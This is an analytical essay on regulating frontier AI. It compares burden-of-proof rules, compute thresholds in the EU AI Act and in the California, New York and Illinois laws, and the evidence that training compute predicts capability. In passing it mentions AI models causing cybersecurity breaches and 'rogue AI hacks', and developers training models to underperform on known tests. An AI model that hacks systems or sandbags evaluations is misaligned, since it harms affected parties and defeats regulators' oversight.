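The Secretary of Commerce could issue a provisional order suspending a model after a "preliminary determination" that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would normally have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but could skip this if the danger was too imminent. Once the order was issued, the developer could ask for a hearing, where the Secretary would have to hand over the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it.

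If the Secretary served a provisional order on 1 March 2027, the developer would have until 11 March to request a hearing. If it made the request on the last day, a decision would be due by 10 April. The provisional order would expire by 15 April unless the Secretary replaced it with a final order based on a full written finding. A final order issued on 12 April would last until 11 July, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding.

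| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who first decides whether to block the model | A federal court | The Secretary of Commerce |
| Who has the burden of proof | The Commerce Department | The Secretary, at a hearing |
| Position before that burden is met | The model stays available | The Secretary can suspend it for up to 45 days |
| How a court treats the government's view | Without deference | Overturns a final order only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful |
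| Independent evaluators | Certify themselves | Need a government licence |

The bills therefore differ less over who has the burden than over who judges the evidence and what happens in the meantime. The Secretary, or a hearing officer the Secretary appoints, would decide whether the Secretary had met the burden. A developer could not go to court before a final order, except to bring constitutional claims. This makes the burden of proof fairly weak. "Adequate evidence" is also vague, and the bill does not require the Secretary to show that a catastrophe is more likely than not.

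The time limits may be the stronger protection for developers, because an order expires unless the Secretary keeps justifying it. But a 45-day suspension could seriously damage a company that sells access to one model. A court that could hear an urgent challenge within a few days would reduce the risk of abuse without leaving a dangerous model on sale for months.

Neither procedure would suit classification. The FRONTIER Act covers developers based on their training compute and assigns further duties based on their size. The Secretary must prove an imminent catastrophic risk only to suspend or restrict a model. If the EU required similar proof before classifying a model, providers would not have to assess systemic risks until the Commission had found an emergency.

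### A regulator that cannot see the model

Supporters of placing the burden on developers reply that a regulator cannot prove what a model can do without access to the model. Requiring the regulator to prove its case without that access would protect developers whether or not their models were safe.

Trahan made a political version of this argument after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had caused cybersecurity breaches. "We can’t run AI safety on the honor system," she wrote, as CFO Dive reported. The disclosures showed that companies sometimes report their own failures, but a regulator cannot know how many others they have missed or kept quiet.

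Mandatory access would answer much of this objection while leaving the burden with the regulator. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the FRONTIER Act would give licensed evaluators access to the largest developers' unredacted records at any time. The government could demand the evaluators' full reports and supporting materials, and could order an extra assessment to check their findings. An evaluator that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the case to the Secretary within 72 hours.

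This would give the Secretary substantial evidence for a hearing, but only about the largest developers. An emergency order could apply to any developer of a model above 10^26 operations, including a start-up with no licensed evaluator. The government would have the same burden of proof for the start-up but much less evidence. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, points out that three of the four kinds of safety incident developers must report need not involve any harm, while the government can suspend a model only over the risk of very large harm. The government could therefore see a series of smaller failures without being able to suspend the model.

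Anthropic's draft also provides for independent evaluators, but without licences or government standards. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expects the evaluators to compete by offering the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. The department would then have to meet a high burden of proof in court with poor evidence.

### Burdens that shift

A law can also split the burden of proof, so that the regulator must first present some evidence of risk and the developer must then rebut it. European employment law does this because workers who suspect discrimination rarely have their employer's records. Under a directive from 2000, a worker must establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination, and the employer must then prove there was none. The directive does not apply this rule to criminal proceedings, which supports treating duties and penalties differently.

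American courts use a lighter version, which the Supreme Court set out in *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973). Once the worker makes an initial case, the employer has to offer a legitimate reason for its decision, but the worker must still persuade the court that discrimination occurred. In a dispute over a model's capabilities, the American approach would force the developer to produce its test results. If the evidence was evenly balanced, the developer would escape classification under the American approach but not under the European one.

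The AI Act's compute presumption resembles a shifting burden in which the Commission's first step is very easy: it needs to show only that training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Legislators could also require the regulator to run a short test and shift the burden only for models the test flags. Suppose the regulator has access to all 200 models above the threshold, and 50 of them have high-impact capabilities. The test flags 45 of those 50 and 30 of the other 150. The developers of 75 models then have to respond, including 30 whose models do not belong in the class. Under the presumption, all 200 models start in the class, including the 150 that do not belong there.

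The drawback is that five highly capable models escape regulation. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm they could do and how quickly the regulator could correct the mistake. A developer might also train its model to do badly on a test it knew in advance, so the regulator would have to keep some of the questions secret and change them regularly. A developer's refusal to give the regulator access could also count as an initial showing, since otherwise the developer could avoid the burden by refusing.

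This design does not work before training, because there is no model to test yet. Legislators could impose temporary precautions based on compute, such as securing the weights, and require the regulator to make its initial showing within a fixed period after training. If the regulator missed the deadline, the precautions would end. Uncertainty about the risk would therefore count against the developer for a few months and against the regulator after that.

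## The case for a fixed line with no rebuttal

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that cover general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations, without anyone having to prove what a model can do. A developer cannot exempt a model above that line by showing that it is weak, and the state cannot extend the law to a model below it, however capable.

### The three state laws

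Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The enacted text defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification.

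Anyone who trains or starts to train a frontier model is a "frontier developer". If the developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has most of the duties.

New York's RAISE Act originally classified developers as large if they had spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, an amendment replaced this with a revenue test. The amended text (New York State Senate, 2026) and Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly), have almost the same definitions as California's law.

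Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, such as losing control of a model that then injures someone. It must also publish a short report with each new model, covering basics such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and summarise the results of their assessments.

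| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
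| Who recommends new definitions | Department of Technology, from 2027 | An office in the Department of Financial Services, from 2028 | The state emergency management agency, from 2029 |

The penalties in the table apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must report incidents, but none of the three laws sets a civil penalty if it doesn't.

The agencies in the last row cannot change the compute figure themselves and can only recommend a change to the legislature. New York's office can make rules to implement the law and add reporting requirements, but the Act gives it no express power over the definitions. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let California's attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists the removal of that power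 among several concessions to the bill's opponents.

California's SB 53 shifts the burden of proof in whistleblower cases but not in its definition of a frontier model. An employee who claims that a company punished them for reporting a danger must show that the report probably contributed to how the company treated them. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have treated them the same way without the report.

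### Executive Order 14110 and South Korea

The federal government used a fixed line before the states did. Under President Biden's Executive Order 14110, companies training models with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the government about their training plans, security and safety test results. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the line was 10^23. The order, since revoked, also required the Secretary of Commerce to update these technical conditions regularly, which the Secretary could have done without new legislation.

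South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, has a compute threshold but not a fixed line. It requires companies to assess and reduce risks throughout the life of any AI system whose cumulative training compute reaches a level set by presidential decree, and to monitor and respond to safety incidents. The decree sets that level at 10^26 FLOP but adds conditions about how advanced the system's technology is and how seriously it could affect people's lives, safety and rights. A company above the compute figure can therefore still argue that its system does not qualify, and it is unclear who has to prove the other conditions.

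### Certainty before training

The main attraction of a fixed line is that a developer can work out its position from its own plans. Suppose it intends to train a dense language model with 400 billion parameters on 50 trillion tokens:

6 × (400 × 10^9) × (50 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

The developer knows that all three state laws will cover the model, and its revenue determines which duties apply. In the EU, it would know that the presumption applies, but not whether a rebuttal would succeed or when the Commission would decide.

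California has written this preference for certainty into the process for revising SB 53. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists what the department must consider when it recommends new definitions. It should aim for simple definitions that companies can apply before training and outsiders can verify. A right to rebut on capability would do badly on all three counts because the tests are complicated, the evidence barely exists before training, and much of the data belongs to the developer.

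A second argument for a fixed line is that allowing rebuttals could defeat one purpose of these laws, which is to gather evidence about large models. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench bad rules, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious risks. It presents SB 53 as a way to produce the missing evidence. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. If legislators want to find out what large models can do, it makes little sense to excuse a developer from reporting based on its own evidence that its model can't do much.

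This argument is convincing for reporting duties. It would not justify making a company pay for expensive safeguards that its model doesn't need.

### The disputes that remain

A fixed line avoids disputes about a model's capability but not all disputes about its training compute. *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them* (Curl, 2025) gives the example of Airbnb, which relies heavily on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models. If Airbnb fine-tuned one for customer service and the original training counted towards Airbnb's total, it might become a large frontier developer. Alibaba did not disclose how much compute it used to train Qwen, so neither Airbnb nor the state could easily check whether the total crossed the line.

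SB 53 may already exclude Airbnb. It defines a frontier developer as someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold, which suggests the company must have done the computing itself. But this is arguable, because the threshold explicitly includes the original training run as well as later modifications. The Commission's guidelines handle the same problem more clearly with the one-third rule. Curl would prefer to limit the definition to companies with a substantial AI development business. He thinks the Department of Technology can make that change, but under the statute the department can only recommend it.

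Developers could also dispute whether their models meet the definition of a foundation model. The developer of a very large protein model might deny designing it for general output, as ESM3's provider could in the EU.

Even a simple numerical line can be hard to verify. None of the three laws lists training compute among the facts a developer must publish about a model. New York and Illinois also require large developers to file statements with the state, but the required contents cover the company, its owners and its contacts. If a company wrongly calculated its total as 9 × 10^25, it could stay silent, and the state would have to discover the mistake from other evidence. The EU's notification duty is stronger here because a provider above the threshold must give the Commission its estimate and explain the method. California could require the same without adding a right of rebuttal.

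### Do light duties justify the lack of a rebuttal?

Supporters of a fixed line can accept that it will cover some harmless models, because covering one by mistake does its developer little harm. The Assembly committee called SB 53 "very light-touch". Whether that justifies giving developers no way to rebut coverage depends on the cost of complying with the duties and the cost of a rebuttal process.

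The break-even condition from the case for a presumption was p × L > (1 − p) × C, where p is the chance that a covered model is dangerous, L is the net loss from leaving a dangerous model out, and C is the cost of regulating a harmless one. If p is 0.25 and lighter duties reduce C from $5 million to $500,000, L has to exceed only $1.5 million instead of $15 million. But lighter duties probably prevent less harm as well. If they prevent a tenth as much, L also falls to a tenth of its former value, and whether the condition holds does not change. Light duties alone therefore do not show that a legislature has drawn its line in the right place.

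The case for allowing a rebuttal is weaker when the rebuttal would cost more than the duties it avoids. Hardly any developer would spend $2 million on a rebuttal to avoid duties costing $500,000, and the state would still need staff who could judge the evidence.

So how light are the state duties? Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to do four things:

- evaluate the model with methods that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
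- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level;
- track and report serious incidents;
- maintain adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

The state laws cover much the same subjects but leave more to the company. A large frontier developer in California must describe in a framework how it approaches testing, mitigation and the security of unreleased weights, and then follow that framework. According to the committee's analysis, SB 53 sets no particular standards for these disclosures. A company could therefore comply by writing an undemanding framework and following it, whereas under Article 55 the Commission could object that its testing or security was inadequate.

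The penalties differ even more. For a company with $10 billion in annual turnover, the EU maximum of 3% would be $300 million, compared with $1 million for a violation in California.

Incident reporting also takes little work if a model is harmless, because its developer should have few incidents to report. The leading companies published safety frameworks before SB 53 required them. Leaving out a rebuttal is therefore easy to defend in California, but the same reasoning would not apply to Article 55, where misclassifying a model could mean years of evaluations and security work.

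Illinois is a harder case because, from 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year and give it access to unredacted records. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's framework and transparency requirements, which include following the developer's own framework. It does not decide whether the model is dangerous, so even a perfect audit would not exempt a harmless model from the law.

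California may also move beyond light duties. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations in November for safety standards set by the state and independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The state could also order an emergency shutdown and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

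If legislators attached mandatory testing to the current definition, the developer of a mediocre model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations could face substantial costs with no way to argue for an exemption. Legislators could then allow a rebuttal, or keep the fixed line for reporting and require further evidence before imposing heavier duties such as testing. A shutdown order would need its own evidence of an emergency, since training compute cannot show that one exists.

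### Dangerous models below the line

A developer wrongly included under SB 53 has to do some paperwork, but if a dangerous model is wrongly left out, no frontier duties apply to it and no official can designate it as covered. The legislature acknowledged in the bill's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future, and said that it might then need to pass another law.

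A model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations might turn out, in February 2027, to give expert-level help with making a pathogen. The European Commission could designate it. California's legislature could amend SB 53 that year, but an ordinary statute would not normally take effect until January 2028. Lowering the line far enough to cover this model would also cover every other foundation model trained with between 8 × 10^24 and 10^26 operations, most of which might be harmless.

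Some of these models may be distilled, meaning that a developer trained a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". The student can come close to the teacher's performance with far less compute, and Curl warns that companies could use this to bypass SB 53. The loophole is widest for a company that distils someone else's model, because that company may never come near the threshold. A company that trains its own teacher above 10^26 is already a frontier developer, and it must have a framework for the teacher if its revenue is high enough.

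New York's original RAISE Act offered a partial solution by including some smaller models distilled from large ones, as Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) explains. The amended definition has no such clause. Restoring the clause would help, although a regulator would need to know which teacher model a developer had used.

Legislators can also set a separate threshold for a particular danger. ESM3's reported training compute, for example, was about a hundredth of the state threshold but ten times the threshold for biological data in Executive Order 14110. Separate thresholds keep the certainty of a fixed rule, but legislators have to anticipate each danger. A threshold for biological data would not catch a small model that was unusually good at hacking.

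When a law imposes light duties, failing to cover a dangerous model matters less, but only because the law would have done little to make that model safer.

### Keeping the line up to date

LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on the study that preceded SB 53, defends thresholds as a way to keep regulation proportionate and narrow, but warns that numerical ones are particularly likely to become obsolete. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, only a handful of models now exceed 10^26 operations, but analysts expect about 30 to do so by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A law written for frontier models could therefore end up covering many ordinary ones.

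Falling prices would contribute to this. If the price of computing halved every two years from 2024, Heim and Koessler's $70 million run would cost less than $9 million by 2030. The $500 million revenue test would exempt small companies from most of the duties, but the duties would still apply to large companies' unremarkable models.

Better training methods cause the opposite problem, because they may let developers build dangerous models with less compute. Raising the line would exclude more ordinary models but also more of these dangerous ones, so a single number cannot fix both problems.

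Annual reviews are a sensible precaution, but they only work if legislators act on them. The first California report is due by 1 January 2027, and New York and Illinois will follow in later years. If only one legislature changes its figure, companies will face different definitions in different states. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring the Department of Technology to align its recommendations with any federal definition that suits the law's purposes.

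An agency with the power to change the threshold could act faster than a legislature. The European Commission has that power over the EU threshold, and the Secretary of Commerce had it under the executive order. But an agency could also use it to extend the law to more companies without a legislative vote, a drawback for those companies that may be why the equivalent provision was dropped from California's bill.

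### Regulating the company instead of the model

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose regulating large AI developers as organisations, with a line such as $1 billion a year in spending on AI research and development. They argue that the compute used for one model is becoming a less useful measure, and that many risks come from how a company operates. Poor security, for example, can expose every model the company has.

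Suppose a company trains ten models with 4 × 10^25 operations each. It uses 4 × 10^26 operations in total, but no single model crosses SB 53's threshold. A spending test could still cover the company. The duties would then concern the company's security, testing and management as a whole, so it would matter less whether one of the ten models was harmless, and a right to rebut that model's classification would be irrelevant.

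The state laws are already partly entity-based because of their revenue test, but revenue is a poor substitute for spending. A start-up that raises $3 billion but has no product to sell could train one of the world's most capable models and still not be a large frontier developer. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's test, it would qualify once it spent enough. The FRONTIER Act's top tier covers only companies that are large in both revenue and AI spending, so the start-up would fall outside that tier too. A Michigan bill, HB 4668, would cover developers based on their spending.

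Spending can be hard to define. A cloud company might say that a new data centre is for its customers, while a regulator might count part of the cost as AI research. But accountants are used to such disputes, and settling them does not require predicting what an unfinished model will be able to do.

A spending threshold is even more likely than a compute threshold to miss a small developer with a dangerous model. The company behind a specialised biological model may never spend close to $1 billion a year. Entity-based rules therefore suit risks from the largest developers' operations. A legislature worried about small, specialised models would still need a power to designate them or a separate threshold for their field.

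### The designs compared

A fixed line still leaves some burden of proof. If a state attorney general sued for a penalty, the state would normally have to prove that the company was covered, including that training took more than 10^26 operations, but neither side would have to prove what the model could do.

| Law | Trigger | Can the developer rebut? | Can the regulator designate a model below the line? | Who must prove capability? |
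|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 FLOP | Yes | Yes | The provider above the line, the Commission below it |
| California, New York and Illinois | More than 10^26 operations, plus revenue over $500 million for most duties | No | No | Nobody |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | More than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for biological data | No | No, but the Secretary of Commerce could change the line | Nobody |
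| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10^26 FLOP, plus conditions on technology and risk | No presumption, but it can dispute the other conditions | No | Unclear |

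## Does crossing the compute line predict capability?

The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities, much as a court presumes that a posted letter arrived. The court's presumption is sensible because most properly addressed letters do arrive. For the Act's presumption to be sensible too, models above the threshold must at least often be among the most advanced.

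The claim that crossing the compute line predicts capability is narrower than the claim that more compute tends to produce a more capable model. Compute could be a good general guide to capability even if most models above the line were ordinary. Similarly, height helps in basketball, but most people over 1.8 metres could not play professionally.

### Compute as a general guide

The evidence for the general claim comes from scaling laws, which are regularities in how a model improves as its developer uses more compute. A language model learns by predicting text, and its "loss" measures how bad the predictions are. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that if a developer divides its compute sensibly between model size and training data, loss falls roughly as

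loss ∝ C^(−0.05)

where C is training compute. Ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, so the loss falls by 11%. That is a small gain, but a regular one, and developers can use small training runs to forecast how a large one will turn out.

Hooker's 2024 paper objected that developers can improve a model in many ways besides adding training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, quote Hooker's complaint that these improvements are "completely ignored by compute thresholds since they don't contribute to training FLOP". Heim and Koessler accept part of this, citing estimates that work done after the main training run can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. But they expect better methods to arrive gradually, and they can tolerate a fair number of mistakes because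 they want compute only as a first filter.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because scaling laws describe models that share an architecture and a training method. If one company trains two models the same way, the one with more compute will almost certainly be better. Hooker's objection matters more when comparing models from different companies or years, which the AI Act requires because it measures each model against the most advanced ones from any provider.

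Training compute can be a misleading guide to capability even among one company's models. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI very likely used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, so ranking the two by compute would put the older model first. Epoch, a research group that estimates the compute behind AI models, attributes the lower compute to OpenAI's decision to focus on post-training a smaller model.

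### A fixed number and a moving frontier

Suppose the leading models of 2023 were trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and a model counts as one of the most advanced if its developer used at least half as much compute with equally good methods. The minimum is then 10^25 FLOP, which is exactly the EU threshold.

Heim and Koessler report that training compute had grown about fourfold a year since 2010. At that rate, the leading models would use 64 times as much compute after three years, or 1.28 × 10^27 FLOP, and the minimum would rise to 6.4 × 10^26 FLOP. A new model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP would still trigger the presumption, although it used only about 3% of that minimum.

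Differences in training efficiency also matter. In the first year, a company whose methods were five times as efficient as the leaders' could train one of the most advanced models with only 2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. A company whose methods were one-fifth as efficient would need 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so it could train a model with 4 × 10^25 FLOP, four times the threshold, and still not have one of the most advanced models.

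If every company doubled its efficiency at once, the same models would still be the most capable. Efficiency gains therefore weaken a presumption about the frontier only when some companies make them before others, or when the gains let leading companies use smaller training runs.

A model that can help someone make a pathogen does not become safer because better models exist, and each gain in efficiency lowers the compute needed to build one. Estimates of how fast that compute falls vary a lot. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that improvements to the core learning algorithm have saved less than a factor of ten since 2018, or about 30% a year. It treats other gains, such as the ability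 to handle longer texts, separately.

A level of ability that required 10^25 FLOP in 2023 would require about 4.4 × 10^23 FLOP by 2026 at the faster rate and 4.6 × 10^24 at the slower one. On either estimate, a developer could match a leading 2023 model with less than half the compute set by the EU threshold.

A threshold meant to track the frontier should rise as leading developers use more compute, while one meant to track a fixed level of danger should fall as better methods reduce the compute needed to reach it. The AI Act is concerned with danger but defines its class of systemic-risk models by the frontier, so it is hard to say whether its threshold should rise or fall. Heim and Koessler see reasons for moving a threshold in either direction. Besides efficiency, they mention how well society can defend itself, how many malicious actors there are, and whether experience shows that models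 of a given size are harmless.

### Counting models above the line

There is no official count of models above 10^25 FLOP. Developers rarely disclose their compute, and most published counts and forecasts rely on Epoch's estimates.

| Source of the figure | Date | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's database, as cited by Pistillo and Villalobos | End of 2024 | About 20 | None known |
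| Epoch's search for models above 10^25 | June 2025 | More than 30 | Not part of the count |
| *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (forecast) | End of 2028 | 103 to 306 | 45 to 148 |

For 2026, the law firm Crowell & Moring put the number above 10^26 at only a handful.

The figures are not fully comparable. Epoch AI's main charts show only models whose compute it can estimate, so a count can rise when Epoch finds a way to estimate an old model's compute, as well as when companies train new models. Epoch's *Large-Scale AI Models* kept a separate list of "unconfirmed" models, whose developers had published too little for an estimate, to avoid omitting well-known ones such as Claude 3. Databases may also list several versions of a model separately, whereas the European Commission treats a provider's later changes to its own model as part of the same model.

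Epoch AI searched more widely for models above 10^25. It went through the large developers' releases, then used public test results, including Chinese leaderboards, to find models from lesser-known developers. It looked for any model that scored at least as well as the weakest of GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra, all of which it already believed were above the line.

This is a reasonable way to find capable models whose developers keep their compute secret, but it would miss a poor model that a little-known company trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, because the model's scores would be too low. Epoch's count therefore probably leaves out some of the models for which the presumption is most clearly wrong.

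Epoch AI calls a model "frontier" if it was among the top five by training compute when it came out. The label is useful for studying trends in compute, but using it as evidence that compute predicts capability would be circular, because the label is based only on compute.

The forecasts share some of these weaknesses. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* uses Epoch AI's data on notable models to build scenarios for how future releases will be distributed by training compute, then counts the models above each threshold. Epoch AI made its own projection from the main inputs to AI development. Agreement between the two would be weaker evidence than it looks, because they draw on much the same history.

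Still, the number of models above 10^25 FLOP will almost certainly keep growing. If companies kept adding ten models every six months, as they did between the first two counts in the table, the total would reach about 100 by the end of 2028, close to the bottom of the forecast range.

The forecast also considers a relative threshold of one tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. Its median estimate is 14 to 16 new models a year that would qualify between 2025 and 2028. The number stays fairly steady because the threshold rises with the largest run.

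### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on X that people outside the company overestimate how much compute it uses. He said that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, "including ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities", and that some took considerably less. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, McCandlish later confirmed that the figure includes post-training.

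Outside estimates had been higher. MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* puts models like Claude Opus at around 10^26 FLOP. Vladimir Nesov, who commented on backslashN's post, had guessed 3 × 10^26 for the first training of the Opus 4 models. After McCandlish's statement, Nesov halved the estimate of the number of chips needed for that training. Errors of this size can put a model on the wrong side of a legal threshold, even though they make little difference to a chart of long-term trends.

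McCandlish attributes much of the recent improvement to better algorithms, not just more compute. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news article on the statement, reports that McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs do not grow much. McCandlish still considers compute essential to AI development but wants regulators to look at what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research, as well as the size of single training runs.

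Some of the best models fell below 10^26 FLOP in the first year that California's SB 53 was in force, which is strong evidence against using that threshold as the only test. SB 53 does not require a company to publish a report on a new model below the threshold, however capable the model is. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if it had trained any model above the threshold, and Nesov thinks its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, probably are above it.

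If Nesov is right, compute still separates Anthropic's very best models from the rest. The word "most" covers a company's small, cheap models as well as its large ones, and McCandlish did not say which Claude models fell on which side of the line. The disclosure is also weaker evidence against the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Anthropic has not said that any leading Claude model took less compute than that, and McCandlish expects a 10^25 threshold to cover more Claude models than a 10^26 threshold does.

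Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish thinks the lower threshold could affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently than they do. Anthropic can easily afford the extra compliance, but its proposal would still put more of its own models under regulation, when it could have kept quiet about its compute.

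McCandlish also blames the 10^26 line for leaving the incident at Hugging Face outside regulation. Pho (2026) reported in September that SB 53 had not covered OpenAI's hack (*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Compute may not be the whole reason, because under SB 53 losing control of a model generally counts as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured. A lower threshold might therefore not have made a purely digital break-in reportable.

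backslashN considers the disclosure bad news for proposed international agreements that would control AI by monitoring large computing clusters. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities require. Nesov guesses that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that methods that became available in 2026 are about three times as efficient. If so, a developer using those methods would need about 10^26 FLOP to match Fable 5.0, which is still ten times the EU threshold.

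### How often is the presumption right?

In a hypothetical market of 240 general-purpose models, 40 were trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Ten of those 40 are at the frontier, so the presumption is right for 25% of the models it covers and wrong for 75%. Five of the 200 models below the line are also at the frontier.

A model above the line has a 25% chance of being at the frontier, compared with 2.5% for a model below it. Compute is therefore very informative in this market, because frontier models are ten times as common above the line as below it. But three out of four models above the line are not at the frontier. Heim and Koessler could correctly point to the tenfold difference, and Hooker to the share of models above the line that are not at the frontier.

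A presumption that is right a quarter of the time is probably wrong about any given model it covers. It can still be good policy if leaving out a frontier model does much more harm than covering an ordinary one, but its supporters then have to defend it by that difference in harm rather than by the predictive power of compute alone.

Several things could explain the five missed models. A developer may have used better training data, or let its model reason for longer when answering, which improves results without adding training compute. It may also have reused an existing model. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that techniques such as distillation can cut training compute by a factor of up to about ten, so a model that would otherwise have taken 8 × 10^25 FLOP might take 8 × 10^24. Companies with little compute have the strongest reason to look for such methods. Epoch AI gives the example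 of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that came close to OpenAI on at least some benchmarks with a fraction of the training compute.

Moving the line reduces one kind of error and increases the other. With invented but plausible figures for the same market:

| Line (FLOP) | Models above it | Frontier models above it | Ordinary models covered | Frontier models missed | Share of presumptions that are right |
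|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^24 | 80 | 13 | 67 | 2 | 16% |
| 10^25 | 40 | 10 | 30 | 5 | 25% |
| 5 × 10^25 | 20 | 8 | 12 | 7 | 40% |
| 10^26 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 9 | 75% |

At 10^26 FLOP the presumption looks much more accurate, but it misses nine of the 15 frontier models. Someone who judged the threshold only by how often the presumption was right would always want to raise it.

A change to the line is better judged by which models it would affect. Raising it from 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 would exclude 18 ordinary models and two frontier models. If covering an ordinary model costs €5 million, as in the earlier example, the change would save €90 million, and would be worthwhile only if each missed frontier model cost less than €45 million. The Commission could also designate the two missed models itself, which would make a higher line less risky if it found them in time.

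The true figures are unknown, partly because the Act does not specify how close to the leaders a model must be, but model counts allow a rough estimate. More than 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP by June 2025. If companies kept adding about 20 a year, the total would be around 60 at the end of 2026, and half would be at least 18 months old. Very few of the older models can still match the leaders, so the presumption would be right about most of the 60 only if nearly every newer model were at the frontier.

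The presumption is probably more accurate for new models, which are the ones that providers have to notify. The forecast for the end of 2028 implies 21 to 79 new models a year above 10^25 FLOP. If about 15 of them come within a factor of ten of the largest training run, they would make up 19% to 71% of the new models. A tenth of the largest run's compute is a lenient threshold for being at the frontier, so the top of that range is too optimistic unless many of these developers are unusually efficient.

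The presumption is therefore weakest for older models, whose providers have no procedure for asking the Commission to reconsider.

### Revising the line

Article 51(3) requires the Commission to keep the threshold in line with the state of the art. It lists "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency" as examples of developments that might call for a change. Algorithmic improvements are a reason to lower the threshold, while increased hardware efficiency is a reason to raise it.

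The Commission would make the change through a delegated act. Under Article 97, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have three months to object and can extend that period by another three. If neither objected, a new figure adopted on 1 March 2027 could take effect in June, or in September if they extended the period. That is much faster than amending the Act, but several leading models could still come out in the meantime.

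The European Commission had apparently not used this power by early December 2026, but it has research to draw on. In October 2025 its Joint Research Centre released six studies by outside experts, including *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* and a proposal for identifying high-impact capabilities. The experts' work had already informed the July 2025 guidelines, which kept 10^25 as the threshold for notification.

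Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would be the simplest way to exclude ordinary models, but it is hard to defend after Anthropic's disclosure because most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, would fall outside the presumption. The Commission would then have to find and assess those models itself.

A relative threshold would follow the frontier automatically. If the largest training run so far took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a threshold at a tenth of that would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP. But a provider would need to know how much compute its competitors had used, and they normally keep that secret. One huge but unsuccessful training run could also raise the threshold for everyone and exempt better models trained with less compute.

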